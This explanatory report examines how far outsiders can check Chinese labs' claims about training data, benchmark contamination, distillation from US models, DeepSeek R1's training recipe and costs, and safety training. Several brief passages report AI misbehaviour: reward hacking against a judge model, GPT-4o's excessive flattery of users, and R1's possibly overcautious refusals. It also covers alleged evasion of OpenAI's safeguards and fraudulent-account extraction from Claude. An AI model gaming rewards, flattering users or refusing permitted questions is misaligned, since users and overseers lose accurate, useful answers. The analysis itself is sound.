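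Moonshot reports that it trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). When it launched K3 in July, it promised further details of the training in a technical report (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* found that Moonshot had released the weights, some of the training infrastructure and its method for collecting data, but not the datasets. A publisher can learn from the collection method what sort of text Moonshot wanted, but not whether Moonshot took its books.

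Alibaba gives the clearest account of how it made synthetic data, though for a coding model and not its flagship. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba took documents from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and had an earlier Qwen model write several questions and answers about each one. The earlier model could skip incoherent or poor-quality documents. Alibaba names both the earlier model and the archive, but Common Crawl contains billions of pages, so knowing that Alibaba used it hardly narrows down which pages ended up in the training data.

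All four labs write more readily about how they cleaned their data than about where they got it. One likely reason is that naming a source, unlike describing a filter, could prompt a lawsuit.

### Checking whether a model trained on a particular text

A publisher that suspects DeepSeek trained V3 on one of its novels can download the weights of V3's base model and try **membership inference**, which tests whether a text is more predictable to the model than comparable text that can't have been in its training data.

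The publisher first collects two sets of passages. One comes from the novel. The other could come from the same author's unpublished drafts, written at about the same time. Software then runs each passage through the model and records how probable the model considered each token that actually came next. From these probabilities it calculates the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the passage:

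loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the passage. If the published passages have clearly lower losses than the drafts, DeepSeek probably trained the model on the novel. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) proposes a refinement that uses only the least probable tokens in each passage, for example the bottom 20%. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while a memorised text contains fewer.

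A low loss on a text does not by itself prove that a model was trained on it. DeepSeek published losses for the test portion of the Pile, a well-known public collection of text. V3's base model scored 0.548 bits per byte, compared with 0.542 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 0.638 for Qwen2.5 72B (lower means better prediction). Qwen's higher loss could mean that Alibaba trained on less of this text, but Qwen2.5 72B is also the smallest of the three models, and larger models tend to predict all text better.

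Most mistakes come from the choice of comparison text. DeepSeek collected V3's training data up to July 2024, so articles published later are unseen, but they also mention new people, products and events, which makes them harder to predict whether or not the model saw the older articles. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that this difference had made some earlier methods look better than they were. They tested several methods on models with public training data, where they could check which texts had been included, and in most settings the methods barely did better than guessing.

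A single passage usually has little detectable effect on a model because developers train on most passages only once or a few times. A publisher can get stronger evidence by combining many passages. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues combined many weak signals in one statistical test, which correctly separated training text from unseen text in several parts of the Pile, with no false positives. This worked because the Pile includes a held-out portion that closely resembles the rest. An author may be able to use unpublished drafts for this comparison, but a newspaper that publishes everything it writes has no similar unseen text.

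Even a sound positive result doesn't identify which copy the developer used. DeepSeek could have bought the novel as an e-book, crawled a pirate site, or collected long extracts from reviews. The method also requires the probability of each token. Anyone can get these probabilities from open weights, but many APIs don't provide them. For a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, outsiders may not be able to run the test.

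### Checking for leaked test questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, is easier to detect than the presence of a single novel, because popular test questions appear on many websites and can enter the data many times. Developers look for it themselves before training. In the R1 supplement, DeepSeek says it deleted any text that shared ten consecutive tokens or words (a 10-gram) with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone.

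That number is not a count of leaked questions, because the filter could also remove unrelated texts that share only a stock phrase with a question. For example, many mathematics problems contain the ten-word phrase "find the sum of all positive integers n such that". The filter would also miss a question that someone had reworded. DeepSeek admits this, and says that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore suffer from contamination. The filter would miss translated questions too, since an English question and its Chinese translation have no 10-gram in common, and this matters more for Chinese labs than for most.

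DeepSeek took a further precaution in post-training by using only mathematics problems from competitions before 2023. This makes it less likely that R1 had trained on problems from the 2024 competitions used to test it. R1 also scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from a dataset published in 2021. The precaution offers much less protection there, because many of those problems come from the same older competitions.

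Outsiders can look for contamination with a **completion probe**. They give the model the first part of a test question, have it continue, and compare the continuation with the original. The probe needs only the model's written output, so it can work through an API, although chat models may start to answer the question instead of completing it. The main source of error is questions that are easy to guess from their first part. Testers can allow for this by giving the same fragments to another model and by repeating the test with questions written after the release of the model being tested.

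In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model completed the remaining 40% word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the correct final answer for 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

The researchers then tested Qwen on a version of LiveMathBench compiled in May 2025, after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5. Qwen completed none of those questions and gave the right answer to only 2.0%. Llama's result shows that most MATH-500 questions are not easy to guess from the first part, and Qwen's result on the new questions shows that it has no general ability to guess how mathematics problems continue. The remaining explanation is that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data. This independent measurement is much stronger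 than most evidence about any lab's data.

The study doesn't show how the questions got into the training data. They had been on the web for years, often with solutions, so Alibaba could have collected them unintentionally. The study also doesn't show how much contamination raised Qwen's score, since a model that can recite a question might have solved it anyway. The findings apply to Qwen2.5, and testing Qwen 3 or Qwen4-Max would require running the probe again.

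*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The paper attributed the gain from random rewards largely to Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. Wu and colleagues suspected instead that the model had memorised test questions that were in its training data. They generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in that data, and on these only correct rewards produced reliable improvement. This result supports the contamination explanation, but arithmetic exercises differ from competition problems in other ways, so Qwen's coding habit may still have contributed.

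Another test uses the order of the questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to a whole test file in its published order with the probability it assigns to random shuffles of that file. If the model never trained on the file, the published order should be no more probable than any shuffle, so it has a one in 100 chance of ranking above all 99 shuffles. The test has a known rate of false alarms, which few other methods do. But it fails if the questions follow a natural order, such as from easy to hard, and it misses questions that entered the training data one at a time.

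Finally, outsiders can **compare scores on old and new questions**. A model that does much better on the old ones may have memorised some of them. The two sets must be equally difficult, which is hard to achieve with existing exams. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American competition held before V3's data cutoff, and 78.8% on a Chinese olympiad held after it. OpenAI's o1-mini scored four points higher on the Chinese exam than on the American one, which suggests that the Chinese exam was slightly easier and that R1 should have done better on it too. R1's nearly equal scores therefore don't rule out memorisation.

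The five-point discrepancy is in the direction that contamination would produce, but it is too small to mean much. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth more than three percentage points. DeepSeek's V3, which shares R1's base model, did four points better on the Chinese exam than on the AIME. If the American questions had leaked into the base model's data, V3 should have benefited as well.

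Newly written questions that imitate an old test allow a fairer comparison. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics, with their scores on about 1,200 new problems written to match it. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. The method works on closed models because it needs no access to weights or probabilities. However, writing the questions takes months of careful work, and they have to stay off the web, which is one reason evaluators keep held-out tests secret.

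### Distillation: the hard case

Labs commonly distill from their own models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both describe doing so. The dispute is about distillation from the models of American companies, whose terms of service forbid customers to use the output to build competing models. To settle it, an outsider has to show where a piece of training text came from, which is harder than showing that the text was in the training data.

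OpenAI raised the accusation in January 2025, soon after the release of R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) cites media reports that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's output. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" for this. In April 2025 a US House committee called it highly likely in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, based partly on OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning. OpenAI told the same committee in February 2026 that people linked to DeepSeek were reaching its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

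When Nature's referees reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It conceded that the base model had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the web, as most language models do. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so readers of the paper cannot check these statements against the data, although the referees could press for details.

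DeepSeek's denial and OpenAI's statement can both be true, because employees could have extracted OpenAI's reasoning without using it to train R1. R1 could also have benefited from OpenAI's work through its base model, even if everything DeepSeek told the referees is accurate. R1 learned through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and software rewards the correct ones. This works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right to begin with. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that V3's base model may have been good at guessing partly because its web data included output from OpenAI's and other companies' models.

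The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The three labs did not immediately respond to journalists' requests for comment.

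DeepSeek's share is less than 1% of the total and would be negligible as pre-training data, but it could matter much more in post-training. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges, they would equal nearly a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used for R1. Anthropic said some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer. A developer would want examples of this kind for training a reasoning model.

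In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. Outsiders can't inspect the information behind the memo, so the accusation is still only a stated claim, even though it comes from the government.

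Account logs could be good evidence of who queried Claude and how, since they record what each account asked, when, and from which address. Thousands of accounts that send similar prompts in a coordinated pattern look very different from ordinary customers, and payment details or addresses may connect them to a company. But the logs don't record what happens to the answers after they leave Anthropic's servers. A lab might save them for training, use them to compare Claude with its own model, or discard them after an experiment. Finding out would require access to the lab's training data.

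Anthropic has not released the logs, so for everyone else the accusation is also a stated claim. Anthropic has an interest in making it, because it competes with the three labs and has campaigned for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But it would also risk its reputation by making a false accusation this specific. An independent auditor could use the logs to check the number of accounts and the link to each lab without publishing customers' conversations.

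The finished models offer weaker evidence, although it gets more attention. Users sometimes notice that a Chinese model calls itself ChatGPT or Claude, or favours the same phrases and layout as an American one. Distillation would explain this, but so would training on web pages crawled after 2022, many of which contain chatbot answers. DeepSeek says the pages it crawled included such answers. Public datasets of chatbot conversations can have the same effect, as can training on the output of another lab's model that was itself trained on Claude's answers.

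A model whose style differs from a competitor's may still have been trained on that competitor's outputs. A developer can rewrite the copied answers in another style before training, or change the model's style afterwards with a few thousand examples, and the model may keep the skills it gained. Similarity in style, or the lack of it, therefore can't establish whether a lab distilled a particular competitor's model.

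Watermarks might provide better evidence. A company can make its model favour certain words according to a secret pattern that readers don't notice. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on such text picks up traces of the pattern, which they could detect with great confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. But the company has to add the watermark before anyone copies the output, and a positive result would again leave open whether the lab collected the text through fraudulent accounts or found it on the web.

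### Questions that the tests can and cannot settle

Tests for training data work best when the tester already has a particular text to check. For a widely copied text such as MATH-500, a completion probe with proper controls can show that a developer very probably trained on it. For a rarer text, membership inference may show the same if the tester has many passages from it and comparable passages that the model has not seen. A negative result is weaker evidence in both cases, because a model can train on a text without retaining enough of it for a test to detect.

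This makes claims of absence easier to disprove than to confirm. Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the model could recite long passages from a hacking manual, the removal must have been incomplete. If it recited nothing from a thousand manuals, Moonshot might have removed them all, or the model might have failed to memorise them, and other manuals would remain untested. DeepSeek's claim that it used no synthetic data for V3 is harder to disprove, because the company has already said that its web pages included AI-generated text. An outsider would have to show that DeepSeek added such text on purpose.

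No test of this kind can produce a full list of sources. Testers can only look for texts they think of, and a corpus of 33 trillion tokens contains far more than anyone could guess. The European Union now requires many developers to publish a summary of their training data. Testers could use these summaries to decide where to look, but they would still have to trust the developer that the summary is complete.

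Testing a model can't show whether its developer acquired a text lawfully. If DeepSeek had trained on a licensed copy of a novel and then repeated the run with an identical pirated copy, it would have ended up with the same weights. The evidence would be in contracts, invoices and crawler logs, which outsiders can see only if a lab opens them to an auditor or a court orders it to. Even then, the auditor would need to confirm that the files provided were the ones used in training and that the lab had left none out. Cryptographic records made during training might one day help confirm this, but a lab can't create them convincingly afterward.

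## Published training and alignment methods, and what others can reproduce

Chinese labs write much more openly about how they train their models than about the data they use. Methods are also easier to check than data, because other groups can try them. DeepSeek's R1 is the best test case. DeepSeek published its training method in January 2025, several groups repeated parts of it within months, and Nature's referees then pressed the company for more detail.

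### How DeepSeek trained R1

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3's base model using only reinforcement learning and no worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and software rewarded the correct ones. In mathematics, the software compared the final result with the known answer, and in programming it ran the code against tests. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between two markers.

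DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because software can't easily check whether a proof is right. It also chose not to use a second AI model to judge the reasoning, since a model in training can learn to get high scores from a judge without improving at the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

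advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model generates eight answers, two of which are correct, and each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

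A correct answer has more influence on training when it is rare. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. If all eight were wrong, none would differ from the mean and the model would learn nothing from that question, so the method depends on a base model capable enough to get some answers right.

GRPO also limits how fast the model changes. A setting called the clip ratio limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in one update. A small penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. GRPO does not need the additional model, usually of similar size, that an older algorithm, PPO, uses to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO in mathematics, but only after careful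 tuning.

DeepSeek reports that during training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its answers grew longer. It also reports that after about step 8,000 the model used the word "wait" much more often as it went back over its own work. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model developed these habits by itself. But at step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and it says this made both scores and answer lengths jump. Outsiders can't tell how much of the later behaviour would have appeared without that change.

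R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained R1 in four stages.

Training began with a **cold start**, a small set of examples meant to give the model a readable style. DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the answers that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model did the same for more of it, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred first-person reasoning because users find it more engaging. It acknowledges that this may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and says that the style mainly reflects its own engineering.

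DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as it had with R1-Zero. It added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered the coding score.

The third stage used **rejection sampling**, in which the model wrote several answers to each question and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Where software could not check an answer, DeepSeek used V3 to compare it with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions, translation and other subjects, then trained V3's base model on the whole set.

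The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DeepSeek as continuing from the second-stage model at this step, but DeepSeek reports in its training settings that it went back to the base model. A group that relied on the survey would start this step from the wrong model.

The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers throughout, but in the final 400 steps it also used two reward models, which score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used them only briefly to limit reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

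DeepSeek published scores for the model after each stage:

| Model | Most recent training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
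| R1-Dev3 | 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Rewards for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The last stage of R1's training barely changed the mathematics score but raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points. DeepSeek released the weights of R1-Zero and R1, so outsiders can test both, but the three intermediate models are not public. The stage-by-stage comparison includes no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show at which stage R1 learned to refuse requests.

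### What other groups reproduced

Three projects show how far outsiders got in the first months after R1's release. Each used a smaller Qwen model, and for each there is a DeepSeek model built on the same base:

| Project | Base model | Project's AIME 2024 score | Score of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 50 | 47 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 48.1 | 47 |

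A three-point difference on the AIME is about one question, so all three projects roughly matched DeepSeek, but none clearly beat it.

Open-R1, run by the AI company Hugging Face, reproduced the part of the R1 paper in which DeepSeek trained small models on R1's answers. DeepSeek had not released its 800,000 examples, so Hugging Face assembled about 350,000 of its own by having R1 solve problems and checking the solutions. Its model did slightly better than DeepSeek's on science and programming questions but worse on the math benchmark MATH-500 (89.0 against 93.5). The project confirms that R1's reasoning can be passed on to a small model, but it can't show how R1 acquired that reasoning, because Hugging Face needed R1 to make the examples.

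DAPO, by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a better test of the reinforcement learning itself. The researchers wrote in March 2025 that DeepSeek's paper had left out key details. When they ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, they got only 30 points on AIME. They reached 50 after several changes, including raising the upper limit on how far each update could increase a token's probability. They published their code and about 17,000 mathematics problems.

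The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper did not give the clip ratio, which limits how far a training update can shift the model. In the later version, DeepSeek reports a value of 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning, where 0.2 is a common choice, and warns that too low a value can harm performance. ByteDance's researchers had already found by experiment that this omitted setting mattered a great deal.

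Open-Reasoner-Zero, led by the Chinese developer StepFun, used PPO instead of GRPO and needed about a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's comparable model. It set one PPO parameter to the value that had worked best in DeepSeek's comparison. Its success suggests that GRPO is convenient but not necessary, and that the essentials are a capable base model, hard questions and a reliable way to check the answers.

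All three projects used Qwen2.5 models. The previous section showed that one of these had very probably been trained on well-known test questions. Comparisons between two models built on the same Qwen base are still fairly sound, since any leaked questions would help both. The absolute scores are less reliable evidence of how much the projects' training improved reasoning.

Later groups can work from the fuller version of the paper, but they would still have to replace DeepSeek's questions. The paper also leaves the number of questions unclear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, which DeepSeek equates to 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 questions, but DeepSeek lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions for reinforcement learning, or 88,000 with some bug-fixing problems that it mentions separately. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the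 one listed, or DeepSeek may have counted the passes differently, and anyone trying to repeat the run would need to know which.

No outside group appears to have repeated the whole four-stage sequence at R1's full size of 671 billion parameters. The reproductions mostly cover mathematics, where the rewards are most objective. They don't cover the final stage, in which DeepSeek rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

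Other labs' results have some bearing on the accusation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the R1 paper for Nature, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not done so, but he thought those results made the published recipe look good enough without it. That removes one reason for suspicion, that the recipe could not have worked alone, but it can't show what DeepSeek used in its own training run.

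### What peer review at Nature added

Nature published the *DeepSeek-R1* paper in September 2025, eight months after it was first made public. At the time, almost no leading commercial language model had been peer reviewed. Scientific American reports that, in response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and gave more detail about its data and safety.

The longer version of the paper is more useful to anyone who wants to repeat the work, because it gives learning rates, batch sizes, the number of questions in each subject, the instructions DeepSeek gave V3 when using it as a judge, and several complete training examples. It also includes a safety report and a table of costs. These additions made some vague claims specific enough for outsiders to test, which is how the mismatch in the number of questions was found.

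Referees mainly judge whether a paper's methods and evidence support its conclusions. They don't normally repeat an experiment of this size. Training R1-Zero alone used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, more than eight days. Referees could run the released weights and check the reported scores, but they couldn't learn from the weights which questions DeepSeek used, how many attempts failed or how long the chips ran.

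Not everyone thought the review went far enough. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post by the writer of a critical commentary on the study, faults the paper's disclosure of training data and its reproducibility. The complaint about training data is hard to dispute. The complaint about reproducibility is fair for the complete R1 model, but the smaller reproductions show that other groups can make the central idea work. Peer review therefore improved the quality of DeepSeek's claims about R1, but it was not an audit with internal access.

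### What the training cost

DeepSeek puts the cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000. Its table is consistent with the rest of the paper:

| Work | Calculation | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 chips × 198 hours | about 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | reported total | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 chips × 80 hours | about 41,000 | $82,000 |
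| Total | | about 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours are also plausible for the amount of work. R1-Zero generated 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Assuming an average length of 10,000 tokens, generating the answers and training on them would have taken roughly 2 × 10²² operations. That is about 54 trillion operations per second per chip, a sixth of the rate in V3's pre-training. Reinforcement learning should be slower, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's capacity idle while it waits for data.

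The $294,000 cost of R1 does not include V3. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), another survey, repeats DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million H800 GPU hours for V3, which comes to about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, or about $5.9 million with R1 included. Such surveys spread the GPU-hour figure widely but don't confirm it, since they take it from DeepSeek.

V3's pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours. This implies that each chip performed about 340 trillion operations a second (see the calculation in the previous section), which is a believable rate.

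This check is much better at exposing a figure that is far too low than one that is moderately low. If DeepSeek had claimed only 300,000 hours, each chip would have had to perform about 3,000 trillion operations a second, which is more than an H800 can do even with 8-bit numbers. But if the run had taken twice the reported hours, each chip would have averaged about 170 trillion, which is unimpressive but possible. Critics suspect that DeepSeek understated its costs, and the arithmetic can't rule out a twofold understatement. That would require the cluster's logs.

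Even if the hours are right, the price covers only the final runs. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Before training R1, DeepSeek also ran trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, which the $294,000 doesn't include. Salaries, failed runs and the purchase of the chips are missing too. The $2 hourly rate is an assumed rental price, and at $3 an hour the same work would cost $441,000.

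Most outside estimates have tried to measure the whole company. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers available to DeepSeek at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at a further $944 million. It based this on an estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H800. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that 50,000 such chips would cost around $1 billion. He used the reported number of chips, so his figure is not independent evidence that DeepSeek had them. He was also arguing for tighter export controls against a competitor.

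Nobody outside the company has published an inventory or invoices to support the number of chips. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, also used chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them for other models and for serving customers, so it would be wrong to attribute the cost of all of them to R1. The billion-dollar estimates and the $5.9 million figure can both be right. The smaller figure approximates the cost of repeating the final runs for someone who already knows how, while the larger ones are meant to cover what a company needs before it can do those runs.

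### What the labs say about safety training

DeepSeek explains how it rewarded R1 for helpful and harmless answers, but says much less about what it counts as harmful. For the helpfulness reward model, it collected 66,000 pairs of answers. V3, another DeepSeek model, judged each pair four times, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The paper includes the instructions given to V3, which were to prefer correct, relevant and concise answers. DeepSeek describes the result as alignment with human preferences, although V3 made the immediate judgments.

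For the harmlessness reward model, DeepSeek compiled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its "predefined safety guidelines". The description of this reward model doesn't include the guidelines, which are among the most important details of the method because they determine what the model learns to avoid. Stanford CRFM also gave DeepSeek no point for disclosing the instructions it gives the people who produce its training data.

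The paper does include 11 safety standards, but these are for a different system, the filter on DeepSeek's own chatbot service. Software first compares the user's message with a keyword list. If it finds a match, V3 reviews the exchange against the standards, and the service can withdraw the answer. The standards prohibit discrimination, advice on crime, invented personal data and predictions of lottery numbers, among other things. They also bar the model from explaining how to get around network restrictions and require it to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", without specifying a country.

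A company that downloads R1 won't have this filter unless it builds one. The filter's standards may or may not resemble the guidelines behind the reward model. DeepSeek's list of topics for its internal safety tests is another clue to those guidelines. It puts surrogacy and euthanasia, which are legal in some countries, under illegal medical practices alongside organ trafficking. If the annotators used the same categories, R1 may have learned to treat surrogacy and euthanasia as crimes everywhere.

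Other developers of open-weight models also disclose little about safeguards designed for such models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined the documents of the ten organisations whose 2025 language models had the most downloads, choosing one model or model family for each. They looked for five kinds of safeguard:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
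- training the model to resist attempts to remove its safeguards
- testing what happens when someone tampers with it
- releasing it in stages
- making copies traceable after release

The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of five safety practices: data filtering, tampering tests, training against tampering, staged release and traceability. Alibaba's Qwen3 report gave one to three sentences to safety-related data filtering, about as much as Google gave it for Gemma 3. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, describing its data filtering in a paragraph and publishing a separate paper on tampering tests. No developer in the group reported any of the other three practices. The gaps are therefore common to open-weight developers in several countries.

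Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may use a technique without mentioning it. They also left out ordinary safety training because it is not specific to open weights, so R1's harmlessness reward model did not count. Companion models that screen a system's inputs and outputs, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, did not count either.

Their selection of models dates from October 2025, and Chinese labs have since announced measures that would fit some of these headings. Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a form of data filtering, and Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.4 is a form of staged release. DeepSeek switched to distilling specialist models for V4, so even a perfect reproduction of R1 would reveal little about how DeepSeek's current models learned to refuse requests.

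### Published rules for behaviour

Some US labs publish what DeepSeek's guidelines would presumably contain. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first released in 2024, sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains how Claude should generally weigh safety, ethics and helpfulness, and why.

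Both documents are the companies' own claims and don't prove what the companies rewarded in training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their full training examples or reward models, so outsiders can't check whether annotators followed the published rules.

Published behaviour guidelines are still useful because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intentions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibited this, so users could show that the behaviour broke the company's rules and wasn't a deliberate choice. OpenAI withdrew the update. By contrast, when DeepSeek's R1 declines a question, users often can't tell whether the refusal follows company policy, results from overcautious training or is a mistake.

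Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 includes some of the written criteria the model uses to judge its own answers. They resemble behavioural rules, favouring clear, relevant and objective answers and discouraging the model from opening with praise for the user. Moonshot admits that the criteria may reward answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. It also says that its safety training began with human-written prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination.

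These criteria cover style more than difficult choices. They specify that Kimi K2 should not flatter people, but not how it should answer a question about a banned political movement or what it should do when a user's interests conflict with a government's demands. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents address many more such conflicts, though they also leave much to the model's judgement.

### Why the recipe doesn't reveal the values

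GRPO can train a model to produce whatever its developer rewards. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question about a political protest. Two decline to discuss it and six give a full account. A developer that considers the full accounts unsafe under its guidelines would give the refusals a reward of 1 and the others 0. Each refusal would have an advantage of +1.73 and each full account −0.58, so training would make refusals more common.

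Another developer could use the same base model, code and settings but reverse the labels. The refusals would then have an advantage of −1.73 and the full accounts +0.58, so the model would learn to answer. Both developers could truthfully publish the same description of their method, including the learning rate. DeepSeek's harmlessness model gives scores rather than just ones and zeros, but the same principle applies.

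A group that reproduces R1's performance on AIME, a mathematics competition, has probably learned almost nothing about how DeepSeek labelled political answers. In February 2025 Perplexity, a US search company, retrained R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China and reported that the model's reasoning scores hardly changed.

R1 could also have acquired its values before the final stage. The 200,000 general examples in the third stage include questions about the model's own identity, and DeepSeek took some of the examples from V3's training set. DeepSeek also used V3 to judge which answers were helpful, so V3's preferences could have passed into R1 even if nobody at DeepSeek intended it. The web pages used in pre-training, which contain a wide range of opinions, are another possible source.

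To learn which values DeepSeek meant to train into R1, an outsider would need the safety guidelines and a good sample of the 106,000 labelled answers. With those, a researcher could check whether the labels followed the guidelines, train a similar reward model and see which answers it scored highest. Without them, researchers can only question the finished model, which can show how it answers but not whether DeepSeek intended those answers.

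## Capability scores: the developers' own and the independent ones

Capability scores are easier to check than training data or safety guidelines, because anyone with access to a model can rerun the tests. Outsiders sometimes reproduce a developer's scores but judge the model differently. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's scores from April 2026 put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, US models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) reproduced one of those scores, ran its own set of tests, and concluded that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

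### How accurate scores can mislead

The developer chooses which test results to publish. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported 35 scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the AI commentator scaling01 (2026) counted 30 tests on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Of the 35 tests, 24 involved images or agent tasks, none involved long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics test among them. In early results later released by the research organisation Epoch AI, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on the very hard problems of FrontierMath. Moonshot's scores may all be correct, but nobody could have predicted the FrontierMath result from them.

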